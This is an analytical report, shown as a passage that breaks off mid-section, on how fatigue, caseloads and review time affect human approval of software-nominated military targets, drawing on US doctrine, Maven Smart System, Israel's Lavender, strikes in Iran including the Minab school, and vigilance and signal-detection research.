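# Reviewer Fatigue, Workload Limits and Minimum Review Time in the Approval of Military Targets

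## What does a person do when approving a target that software has proposed?

Target approval is the procedure an armed force uses to decide whether it may attack a particular object, place or person. Analysts once found most possible targets by hand, in photographs, drone video and intercepted messages, and a constant shortage of analysts limited how many they could find. Programs that recognise vehicles, buildings or patterns of behaviour in sensor data now propose targets faster than people can examine them closely, but a person usually still has to approve each one before a strike.

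A *nomination* is a proposed target awaiting a decision, whether a program or an analyst proposed it. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept or reject it. Some nominations are wrong because the software erred, the data were bad or an enemy deliberately caused the error. Human review protects people only to the extent that the reviewer rejects these nominations. Long hours, heavy caseloads and little time for each case could all weaken that protection.

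### From sensor to strike

The United States publishes its procedure in unusual detail, chiefly in *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual that all its services share. Suppose a drone films a truck with a long covered load, parked beside a warehouse. A computer-vision program compares the shape with shapes it has learned and labels the truck a missile launcher because the estimated probability is above a threshold that somebody chose. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) explains that in face recognition, a higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more real ones. The same trade-off applies to identifying trucks.

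An intelligence analyst next looks at what the software has found. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes how this worked for a five-person artillery team at an American air operations centre in Qatar. The software filtered the data by parameters its users had set and passed the results to an analyst. Operations staff then had to validate the result against the commander's objective before the target could go to the system that generates fire missions. In the fuller procedure of *JP 3-60*, analysts also open an electronic folder on the truck and add intelligence, planning and legal information until the truck qualifies as a candidate target.

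The candidate target may then go to vetting, where the national intelligence agencies check whether the analysts have characterised it correctly. Vetting is optional, and a doubtful answer from the agencies does not bind the commander. Commanders are supposed to reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. American doctrine was therefore already rationing scrutiny because of workload in 2018.

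Validation is a separate check, normally done by a board. Its members confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and their property, a step called collateral damage estimation in doctrine. The manual does not allow decisions based on the numbers alone, and it requires cases above a set level of concern to go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. According to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the Brennan Center for Justice found in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had closed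 the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked on civilian harm.

The commander receives a ranked list of targets, with short briefs that staff condense from the folders. The commander approves the list, rejects it or approves it with changes. Authority to engage then passes to the crews who fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage after the strike.

Each reviewer starts from what the previous one handed over, so their checks are weaker than independent ones. A lawyer who is told that a truck is a missile launcher will correctly answer that missile launchers are lawful targets. If the truck is actually carrying drainpipes, someone has to go back to the images, or get new ones, to discover the mistake.

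### Planned targets, fleeting targets and incoming fire

How much of this happens, and how fast, depends on the kind of target. *Deliberate* targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to put in a plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an order that covers 24 hours of flying, and they may have five such orders in hand at once. *Dynamic* targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan or change after staff have written it, and staff may have to finish it in minutes. Whether a target moves has little to do with the distinction, since planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets. Allies make the same distinction, and the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) dropped the older labels "planned" and "immediate" to match.

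A fleeting target is supposed to get the same checks as a planned one, in less time. Staff find it, fix its position, track it, decide on it, engage it and assess the result. Positive identification, meaning confirmation from observed characteristics that the object is what they think it is, happens while they fix its position, and validation happens at the start of the decision step. The U.S. Air Force advises commanders to consider running steps at the same time to save minutes. *JP 3-60* states that staff may know a fleeting target in less detail before they strike it, and that coordination and approval may be much shorter when one aircraft both finds and attacks it. The person approving the strike may therefore have less information as well as less time.

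Defence against incoming fire is different because a ship's crew has only seconds to judge a missile already in flight. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026), a short essay by a writer with a defence background, distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches the system act and can abort. Close-in defences often leave only the second role. If a rule made the crew study each missile for longer than its flight time, they could not shoot it down, so limits on review are better suited to planned and fleeting targets.

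### What Maven Smart System shows the reviewer

Much of this work in the American forces now runs through Maven Smart System, a *decision-support system*, meaning software that gathers information and makes recommendations while a person decides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Its main builder is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public account. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models let users question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported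 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* reproduces the talk with screenshots. A vehicle appears in drone video with a coloured box around it. The operator right-clicks and chooses "Nominate to board". The vehicle is added as a card to a board whose columns run from deliberate and dynamic targets through weapon pairing and execution to damage assessment and completion. The software ranks the available aircraft and vehicles by time to target, distance, fuel and munitions, and the operator approves one.

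None of those columns is labeled as a legal check or an estimate of civilian harm before the strike. Staff may do that work in one of the columns or in another program, but the demonstration doesn't show whether they do.

According to the two American manuals, the reviewer must confirm that the object is correctly labelled and is at the given coordinates. Attacking it must still serve the commander's aims, and the law, the rules of engagement and any restriction on that target must allow the attack. The expected civilian harm must be acceptable with the chosen weapon, and the strike must not disrupt other friendly operations. In the demonstration, the software gives a lot of help with choosing the weapon. For the most basic check, confirming what the object is, it shows a box around a shape, though the user can call up other sensors on the same map.

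CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its most striking evidence is a comparison from army exercises, first published in Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measures output and does not show how many wrong nominations either group caught. *How the Military Is Using Palantir*, published by Pirate Wires, recounts that before Maven, staff passed targets along by whiteboard, PowerPoint, chat and email. Much of that copying was wasteful, but it meant that another person read the target each time.

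The reviewer may have even less to do. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports trials in which a soldier approved a target on a phone or tablet and passed it on. A Palantir representative also described a case in which software sent the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm it by releasing the missile. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes an eight-hour standard course for operators that was in development in 2026.

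### How a nomination comes to be wrong

Software can misread an image. Soldiers in the exercises that Probasco studied noticed that detection got worse when the weather changed, and the developers then improved the program. The soldiers had noticed a decline over many detections, which is easier to see than one bad label.

Data can also go out of date. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) summarises media reports that American forces struck a school in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, in a building that had earlier served as a military complex. Iran said 168 children were killed. The reports do not establish why the school was struck, but a record of a building's former use can get people killed if it is not updated.

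An opponent can also cause the error on purpose. The simplest method is a decoy, such as a dummy launcher made of wood or inflated fabric, with the shape the software was trained to find. Opponents can also supply false data to other sensors and sources. A transmitter can imitate a radar, a fighter can hand a tracked phone to somebody else, and an informer can lie. Camouflage mostly hides real targets, so the software fails to nominate them. But disguise can also lead to wrong nominations. For example, when fighters travel in civilian trucks, ordinary civilian trucks begin to look suspicious.

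Someone making a decoy, unlike a software fault, can study what the reviewer is likely to check and design it to pass those checks. Even a decoy that fails takes up review time, because somebody still has to examine it.

### Review as a detection task

Psychologists describe watchkeeping as a search for signals among things that are not signals. In target approval, the signal is a wrong nomination. The reviewer adds safety only by finding targets the software should not have proposed, although the job can seem to be confirming targets. The reviewer can reject or approve a wrong nomination, and can approve or reject a correct one, so there are four possible outcomes.

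| | The nomination is wrong | The nomination is valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects it** | Hit: a justified rejection | False alarm: a valid target lost |
| **Reviewer approves it** | Miss: approval of a wrong target | Correct approval |

Textbooks call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection" because the observer rightly reports no signal. That name would mislead here, because the reviewer approves the nomination. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. The table excludes any launcher that the software overlooked, since the reviewer never sees it.

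Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reviewer catches wrong nominations. Andersin relates a press report that Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended people in Gaza as targets, was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that figure is right, about ten nominations in every hundred are wrong. A reviewer who approves all hundred without looking makes the right decision about ninety times but catches none of the errors.

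The catch rate alone can mislead too. Suppose one reviewer rejects eight of those ten wrong nominations and four valid ones, while another rejects the same eight and forty valid ones. Their catch rates are equal, but the first is much better at telling wrong from valid. This ability is called *sensitivity*. The *criterion* is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a signal, which here means rejecting a nomination. A reviewer under orders to keep up the pace may start to want near-proof of an error before rejecting. Catches and false alarms then both fall, although the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed. A commander who orders staff to reject whenever in doubt lowers the criterion, so they catch more wrong nominations but also reject more valid ones. Better images might raise the catch rate without causing more valid nominations to be rejected.

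A reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong nominations they reject, can be measured only if someone eventually learns which nominations were wrong. In war that may take months or never happen, so the rate is hard to work out from combat records.

### Four kinds of strain and three kinds of limit

Stanley argued that watching drone video should be automated because people were staring at screens for 16 hours a day. "They get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," Stanley said, according to Flecto's transcript. Working that long strains people in several ways at once, and these strains need different remedies.

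*Time on task* is how long someone has been watching or reviewing without a break. *Review time* is how long they spend on one nomination, and the number of cases is how many nominations they decide in a shift. Fatigue from lost sleep depends on the hours before the shift as well as those within it. These strains can occur separately. A reviewer in the first ten minutes of work after a full night's rest may still get only twenty seconds for each nomination. Another may have ten minutes for each but be in the fifth hour without a break. A third may have been awake since the previous morning but have only two nominations to decide all night. In practice the strains tend to occur together, partly because shorter reviews let a reviewer decide more nominations in the same time. Four hours of continuous work comes to 120 nominations at two minutes each, or 60 at four minutes each. A comparison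 of reviewers with many and few nominations that does not hold review time constant cannot show whether the number of nominations or the short review time did the harm.

A *minimum review time* is a rule that nobody may approve a nomination until a set time has been spent on it, though a reviewer can let that time pass while looking at something else. A *workload cap* limits the number of cases or hours that one reviewer takes on in a period. A cap on hours limits continuous time on task only if it also requires breaks, because an eight-hour limit without them still allows eight unbroken hours.

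A *queue limit* restricts how many nominations may await review at once. It reduces the backlog, and with it the pressure on a reviewer to hurry each case, but it does not act directly on any of the four. None of the three rules restores lost sleep, and a reviewer can comply with all of them after a night awake, so a separate rule about rest is needed.

The limits also affect one another. With a minimum of five minutes per nomination, a reviewer can clear at most twelve an hour. If the software produces thirty an hour, eighteen are left over, and the force has to find more reviewers, hold those nominations back or let them lapse.

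## How long do reviewers reportedly spend on each target?

The few review times that officers have described in public are far shorter than five minutes per nomination. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has released measurements, so outsiders rely on officers' estimates of their own pace, results from exercises and counts of targets struck. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would need to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to check each target. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether staff still vet targets properly at the higher speed.

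### Twenty seconds a name in Gaza

The best-known estimate, about 20 seconds per target, comes from journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. A follow-up +972 article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, reports that the investigation had six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers.

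According to the officers cited in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to treat some rescuers' habits as signs of membership.

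According to the part of the original investigation reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each name. In a longer quotation in Common Dreams, this officer, known only as "B.", reported handling dozens of names a day. At first the staff checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later they checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. If he was, they had permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

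The 20 seconds covered only the check on who the target was. Somebody also had to estimate the harm to civilians, so people spent more than 20 seconds in total on each strike. B. did not say how long the estimate took.

The 20-second figure also comes from a single source in the original passage, although +972 Magazine's follow-up attributes it to "intelligence officers". Meyer summarizes the officers as agreeing, less specifically, that they spent only seconds on each name. It is reasonable to believe that several of them described very short checks, but less safe to treat 20 seconds as an average for the whole army.

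Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so a shortage of working hours alone does not explain B.'s pace, although other duties may have filled the rest of the day. The officers told Meyer's sources that the checks were quick because the list was very long and most people on it were of low importance. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* also relays testimony given to the Guardian that superiors pressured staff, shouting at them to bring more targets. Before October 2023, according to the same testimony, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off.

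At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,080 hours, or four weeks for a team of 20. An army that wanted longer checks could probably have found the staff, unless all the names needed a decision at once.

Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and found it 90 per cent accurate, and that the army approved the program's extensive use based on that result. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. The published accounts do not give the sample size or the standard of proof the checkers applied, and +972 Magazine calls the program's criteria lax. The accuracy rate may also leave out errors B. described, in which a suspect had given his phone to a son or an older brother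 and the army bombed whoever was carrying it.

Checking for a male voice would stop a strike on a woman who had the suspect's phone, but not on a brother who had it. A reviewer who checked only for a male voice could listen for 20 minutes and still approve the brother. Reviewers with more time would have caught a larger share of mistakes only if they had also used it to check whether the man belonged to an armed group.

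### The Israeli reply

In its response to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm before each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets this reply beside the accusations and notes that the military rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender again on 7 April.

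The military's reply gives no review time and does not address the 20-second figure. It describes what the rules require, whereas B. described what the staff did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers treated a voice check as the independent examination. But the investigation's sources said the army did not require a thorough check, and the military said it did. Whether Lavender counts as AI or as a database matters less here, because either way the safeguard depends on an analyst taking a fresh look at the evidence.

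Later work has not settled the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concluded that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders, though it judged that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. These flaws are a reason to expect wrong nominations, but they do not show how long reviewers spent checking for them.

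A second Israeli program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), marks buildings rather than people. The Conversation repeats an earlier +972 report that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically". According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and the military said it was using AI to select many of them. None of these accounts gives a review time for buildings, so they don't show whether B.'s 20 seconds applies to Habsora.

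### Eighty an hour, and the aim of a thousand

The closest American equivalent also comes from one officer, who told Manson for a 2024 Bloomberg article that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target with the software and two minutes without.

Whether scrutiny fell by more than half depends on how the officer spent the original two minutes. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such software, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, an officer with two minutes would have spent less than four seconds on analysis. If Maven does all the gathering, an officer with 45 seconds could examine the evidence more closely than one who used to have two minutes. But Cukor was speaking loosely, and about intelligence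 work in general rather than sign-offs, and he has an interest in the software's reputation. Nobody has published the share of errors the officer caught at either speed, which would settle the question.

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go further, with units making 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, repeated the aim at a conference covered by Breaking Defense (2025). Those decisions would include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the aim is not 1,000 strikes an hour. Whitworth also said that, in an exercise, one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Much of that time could have been spent waiting or copying files between systems, so the reduction is weak evidence of how long a person looked at the target.

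Readers sometimes divide the thousand decisions an hour among the cell of about 20 people that matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. That gives each person 50 decisions an hour, or 72 seconds per decision, but only if all 20 review and no case needs a second look. If only five can approve targets, each has 18 seconds per case. If all 20 review but every case needs two people, each has 36 seconds. To reach a thousand an hour at the officer's pace of 80, the Army would need 13 people doing nothing but sign-offs.

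The calculation also combines the size of a real cell with a rate, a thousand an hour, that is only a hope for the future. The 20-person cell reached its result in exercises in which the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco, who interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024, gives no hourly rate for the cell. Seventy-two seconds is therefore a fair guide to what the goal would require of a cell that size, but it is not evidence of how fast any cell has worked.

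Other figures measure how many targets the software can handle. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. An unnamed official in her book, whom CSIS cites, described the same fivefold gain. If people reviewed all 5,000 at two minutes each, they would need about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. At 45 seconds each, they would need eight shifts. Manson thinks that staff are losing the ability to cross-check as the process accelerates. Her reporting gives one reason this could happen even if the final reviewer takes as long as before. Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person, and she told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three and leaving a person as supervisor at a fourth.

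### What the strike counts from Iran can and cannot show

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total for the first month. Stanley's timing fits better with the official count of 7,800 that Manson cited in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast released four weeks into the war.

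A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is about one every four minutes. Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* does a similar calculation with another of Stanley's figures, turning 2,000 targets in 96 hours into one every three minutes. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the average time between targets hit. That would equal the review time only if one person reviewed every target, one after another, during the strikes.

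To get from a count to a review time, one needs to know how many people reviewed and how often they reviewed each case. If *R* reviewers each spend *H* hours reviewing *N* nominations, and each nomination must pass *k* of them, then the average time that each reviewer has for one nomination is

*t* = (*R* × *H*) / (*N* × *k*).

Suppose 50 people review for 12 hours each, and three of them must approve each of 1,000 nominations. Each reviewer then has 12 minutes per nomination. With ten reviewers, that falls to less than two and a half minutes, or just over seven if only one of them has to review each nomination. All three arrangements could produce 1,000 strikes in a day. The count of strikes also omits rejected nominations, which take time to review. If the 50 people rejected half of the nominations, they would have to review 2,000 to produce 1,000 strikes, with six minutes for each review.

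Some of the hours spent on a target may also come before the day of the strike. Planners may have studied a fixed site for months, and such sites are likely to make up many of the targets on the first day of a war that one side has spent weeks preparing. Manson told Bateman that other targets would have been moving or missing from the list of those already chosen, and any review of these had to take place during the campaign itself. The published totals do not separate these two groups or make clear what counts as one target. An Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that munitions hit at least five buildings in a single Iranian compound, and a compound like that could be counted as one target or as five.

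Israel's 22,000 targets in about 68 days average about 320 a day, and the American total in Iran averages about 340. These similar rates don't show whether American reviewers spent seconds, minutes or hours on each target.

Officials and critics have described the pace of the Iranian campaign, but they have not timed a review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that people would always make the final decision but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. He did not say which processes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September.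 They may well be right, but these are judgements rather than measured times, and Manson cautioned that AI need not be the reason for the high strike count.

### Was review time a cause of the Minab school strike?

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while American senators cited reports of at least 175 dead. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the public account depends almost entirely on unnamed officials, who have told reporters that American forces were responsible and that the intelligence was out of date.

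A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), describes the reported failures. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database staff use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years without correcting the database. A separate letter from Senator Kaine's office criticizes the department for repeatedly revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

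The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the main database as a 1980s product that still needs much manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. The images behind the school's entry were reportedly seven years old.

A reviewer who trusted that entry could have studied it for an hour without learning of the analyst's note. Extra time would have helped only a reviewer who used it to order a new image or search outside the database. The target was reviewed repeatedly, but each reviewer apparently worked from the same outdated record, so the number of signatures can be a poor measure of how carefully a target was checked.

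Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the target-development software and repeatedly prompted staff to verify the intelligence again.

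If this is accurate, commanders decided to skip a verification step partly because of time pressure, but there is no report that a reviewer had too little time at the screen. A minimum review time would not have forced anyone to do the missing verification, because a reviewer could have let the time pass without checking anything. Software that blocked approval until someone had verified the site again would have addressed the reported failure more directly.

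It is still unclear whether commanders used the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the newspaper could not establish whether it took place. It is also unclear how much AI had to do with the error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more probable, but O'Connor mentions later reports of over-reliance on AI. The outdated record certainly predates the wartime software. Workload may have helped keep it in place, since Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, recalled that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

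Catch rates are hard to obtain, as the aftermath of the strike shows. Analysts finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence, according to Cohen's sources. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a military that does not check cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

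### The figures side by side

| Figure | Source | What it measures | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 seconds per name, dozens a day | "B.", quoted by Longreads and Common Dreams | One officer's estimate of the identity check, without the estimate of civilian harm | Moderately for very short checks, since other officers agreed; weakly as an average. The Israeli military gave no figure of its own |
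| 37,000 people marked | Unnamed officers, summarised by Meyer | The list at its largest; no review time | Moderately; the military denies that it was a list of approved targets |
| About 10% errors | Unnamed officers, reported by Ynetnews | An internal check of a random sample; no review time | Weakly; sample size and standard of proof unknown |
| 80 sign-offs an hour with Maven, 30 without (45 seconds and two minutes) | One American officer, speaking to Manson | The officer's estimate of his own pace | Moderately as one person's pace; it gives no catch rate |
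| 1,000 decisions an hour (72 seconds each if 20 people all review) | Probasco; Breaking Defense | An Army aim; nobody timed a review | Well as a statement of ambition, not at all as practice |
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Probasco | Staff numbers in exercises and in the 2003 war | Moderately for output; it cannot yield a review time |
| 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 | Manson, via GZERO Media | What the system can process | Moderately for capacity; it cannot yield a review time |
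| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (one every 86 seconds) | CSIS | Targets struck in Iran | Well as an official count; it cannot yield a review time |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (one about every four minutes) | Stanley, via Breaking Defense | Targets struck in Iran | Well as an official count, though the definition of a target is unclear; it cannot yield a review time |
| No review time published for the Minab school | Senator Schiff's office; Cohen | Reported database failures and bypassed warnings | Moderately; several outlets agree, but the sources are unnamed and the official findings unreleased |

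## How does detection change the longer a person keeps watch?

The share of errors that reviewers catch is hard to measure in war, but psychologists have measured something similar in the laboratory since the 1940s. There, the experimenter plants the signals and so knows which ones people missed. In hundreds of experiments, people detected a smaller share of signals the longer they watched. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement* and still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for target review because a reviewer who can no longer spot errors needs different help from one who spots them but has become reluctant to object, or one who has stopped looking.

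### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that German submarines produced. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the attention of tank crews, recounts that the operators missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to find the best shift length for radar operators.

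Mackworth built a simplified radar display, a blank white dial with a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. The usual step was 0.3 inch, according to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inch instead, and participants had to press a key when they saw it. There were 12 double jumps every 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

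Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar pattern. The loss is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67 to 85 per cent of signals at the start and 50 to 75 per cent at the end.

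Shalev reports that participants in Mackworth's experiment recovered completely if they took a half-hour break after their first half hour. Noyes adds that shorter watches and feedback on performance also helped, and that amphetamines did for a while. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, an interruption of only 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the loss of detections.

Accounts differ on whether urging people to try harder helped. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev describes two versions of the experiment. In one, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and the caller encouraged them to try harder. In the other, participants were told to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft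 entering a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference. The 2025 history treats the phone call as an interruption, which may be why the two accounts disagree. Since the call both interrupted and encouraged people, the experiment can't show which helped. The danger-zone result is a reason to doubt that reminding target reviewers of the stakes would keep them alert.

Mackworth's curve alone does not justify a particular shift length for target reviewers. In *Developing a Predictive Model for Vigilance Performance*, See describes it as a critical gap that, after some 70 years of experiments, researchers still cannot predict how well people will do on a given watch.

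### Sensitivity and criterion in numbers

Mackworth counted only detections, which fall whether people lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize the field in general for this in *Beyond detection rate*. Distinguishing lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion also requires the false-alarm rate.

Suppose each nomination gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong nominations tend to look more wrong than valid ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, represents each set as a bell curve of the same width and assumes that the reviewer rejects anything above a cutoff. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint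 between them. Both come from two observed rates:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 7 per cent becomes about −1.5. Hits are rejections of wrong nominations, and false alarms are rejections of valid ones. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approval.

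If a fresh reviewer rejects 84 per cent of wrong nominations (hits) and 7 per cent of valid ones (false alarms), *d′* is 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5 and *c* is −½ (1 − 1.5) = 0.25. The rates can be recovered from *z*(hit rate) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(false-alarm rate) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. If the reviewer grows more reluctant to object, so that *c* rises to 0.75 while *d′* stays at 2.5, the *z* values become 0.5 and −2, and the rates fall to 69 per cent and 2 per cent. If *d′* instead drops to 2.0 while *c* stays at 0.25, the reviewer rejects 77 per cent of wrong nominations and 11 per cent of valid ones.

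Attention can also lapse completely, so that the reviewer approves a nomination without taking it in. The table shows how all three changes affect the review of 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, matching the error rate officers reported for Lavender. The counts use unrounded rates.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong nominations approved, out of 100 | Valid nominations rejected, out of 900 |
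|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (*d′* 2.5, *c* 0.25) | 84% | 7% | 16 | 60 |
| Criterion rises to 0.75 | 69% | 2% | 31 | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls to 2.0 | 77% | 11% | 23 | 95 |
| Lapses on a tenth of cases | 76% | 6% | 24 | 54 |

The stricter criterion nearly doubles the number of wrong targets approved, from 16 to 31, but total mistakes fall from 76 to 51 because the reviewer wrongly rejects far fewer valid targets. A commander who tracked overall accuracy would conclude that the reviewer had improved during the shift.

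The lapses are also easy to mistake for a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion. With rates of 76 per cent and 6 per cent, the formulas give a lower *d′* (about 2.25) and a higher *c* (about 0.43), although neither changed on the cases the reviewer examined.

### Which of them changes?

Researchers disagreed as soon as they applied these measures to watchkeeping. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory concluded in 1963 that people became stricter about reporting signals but could still tell signals from non-signals just as well. However, detections did not fall in that study. In 1965 the same researchers showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, asked them to pick out slightly brighter ones and had them state how sure they were each time. *d′* again held steady.

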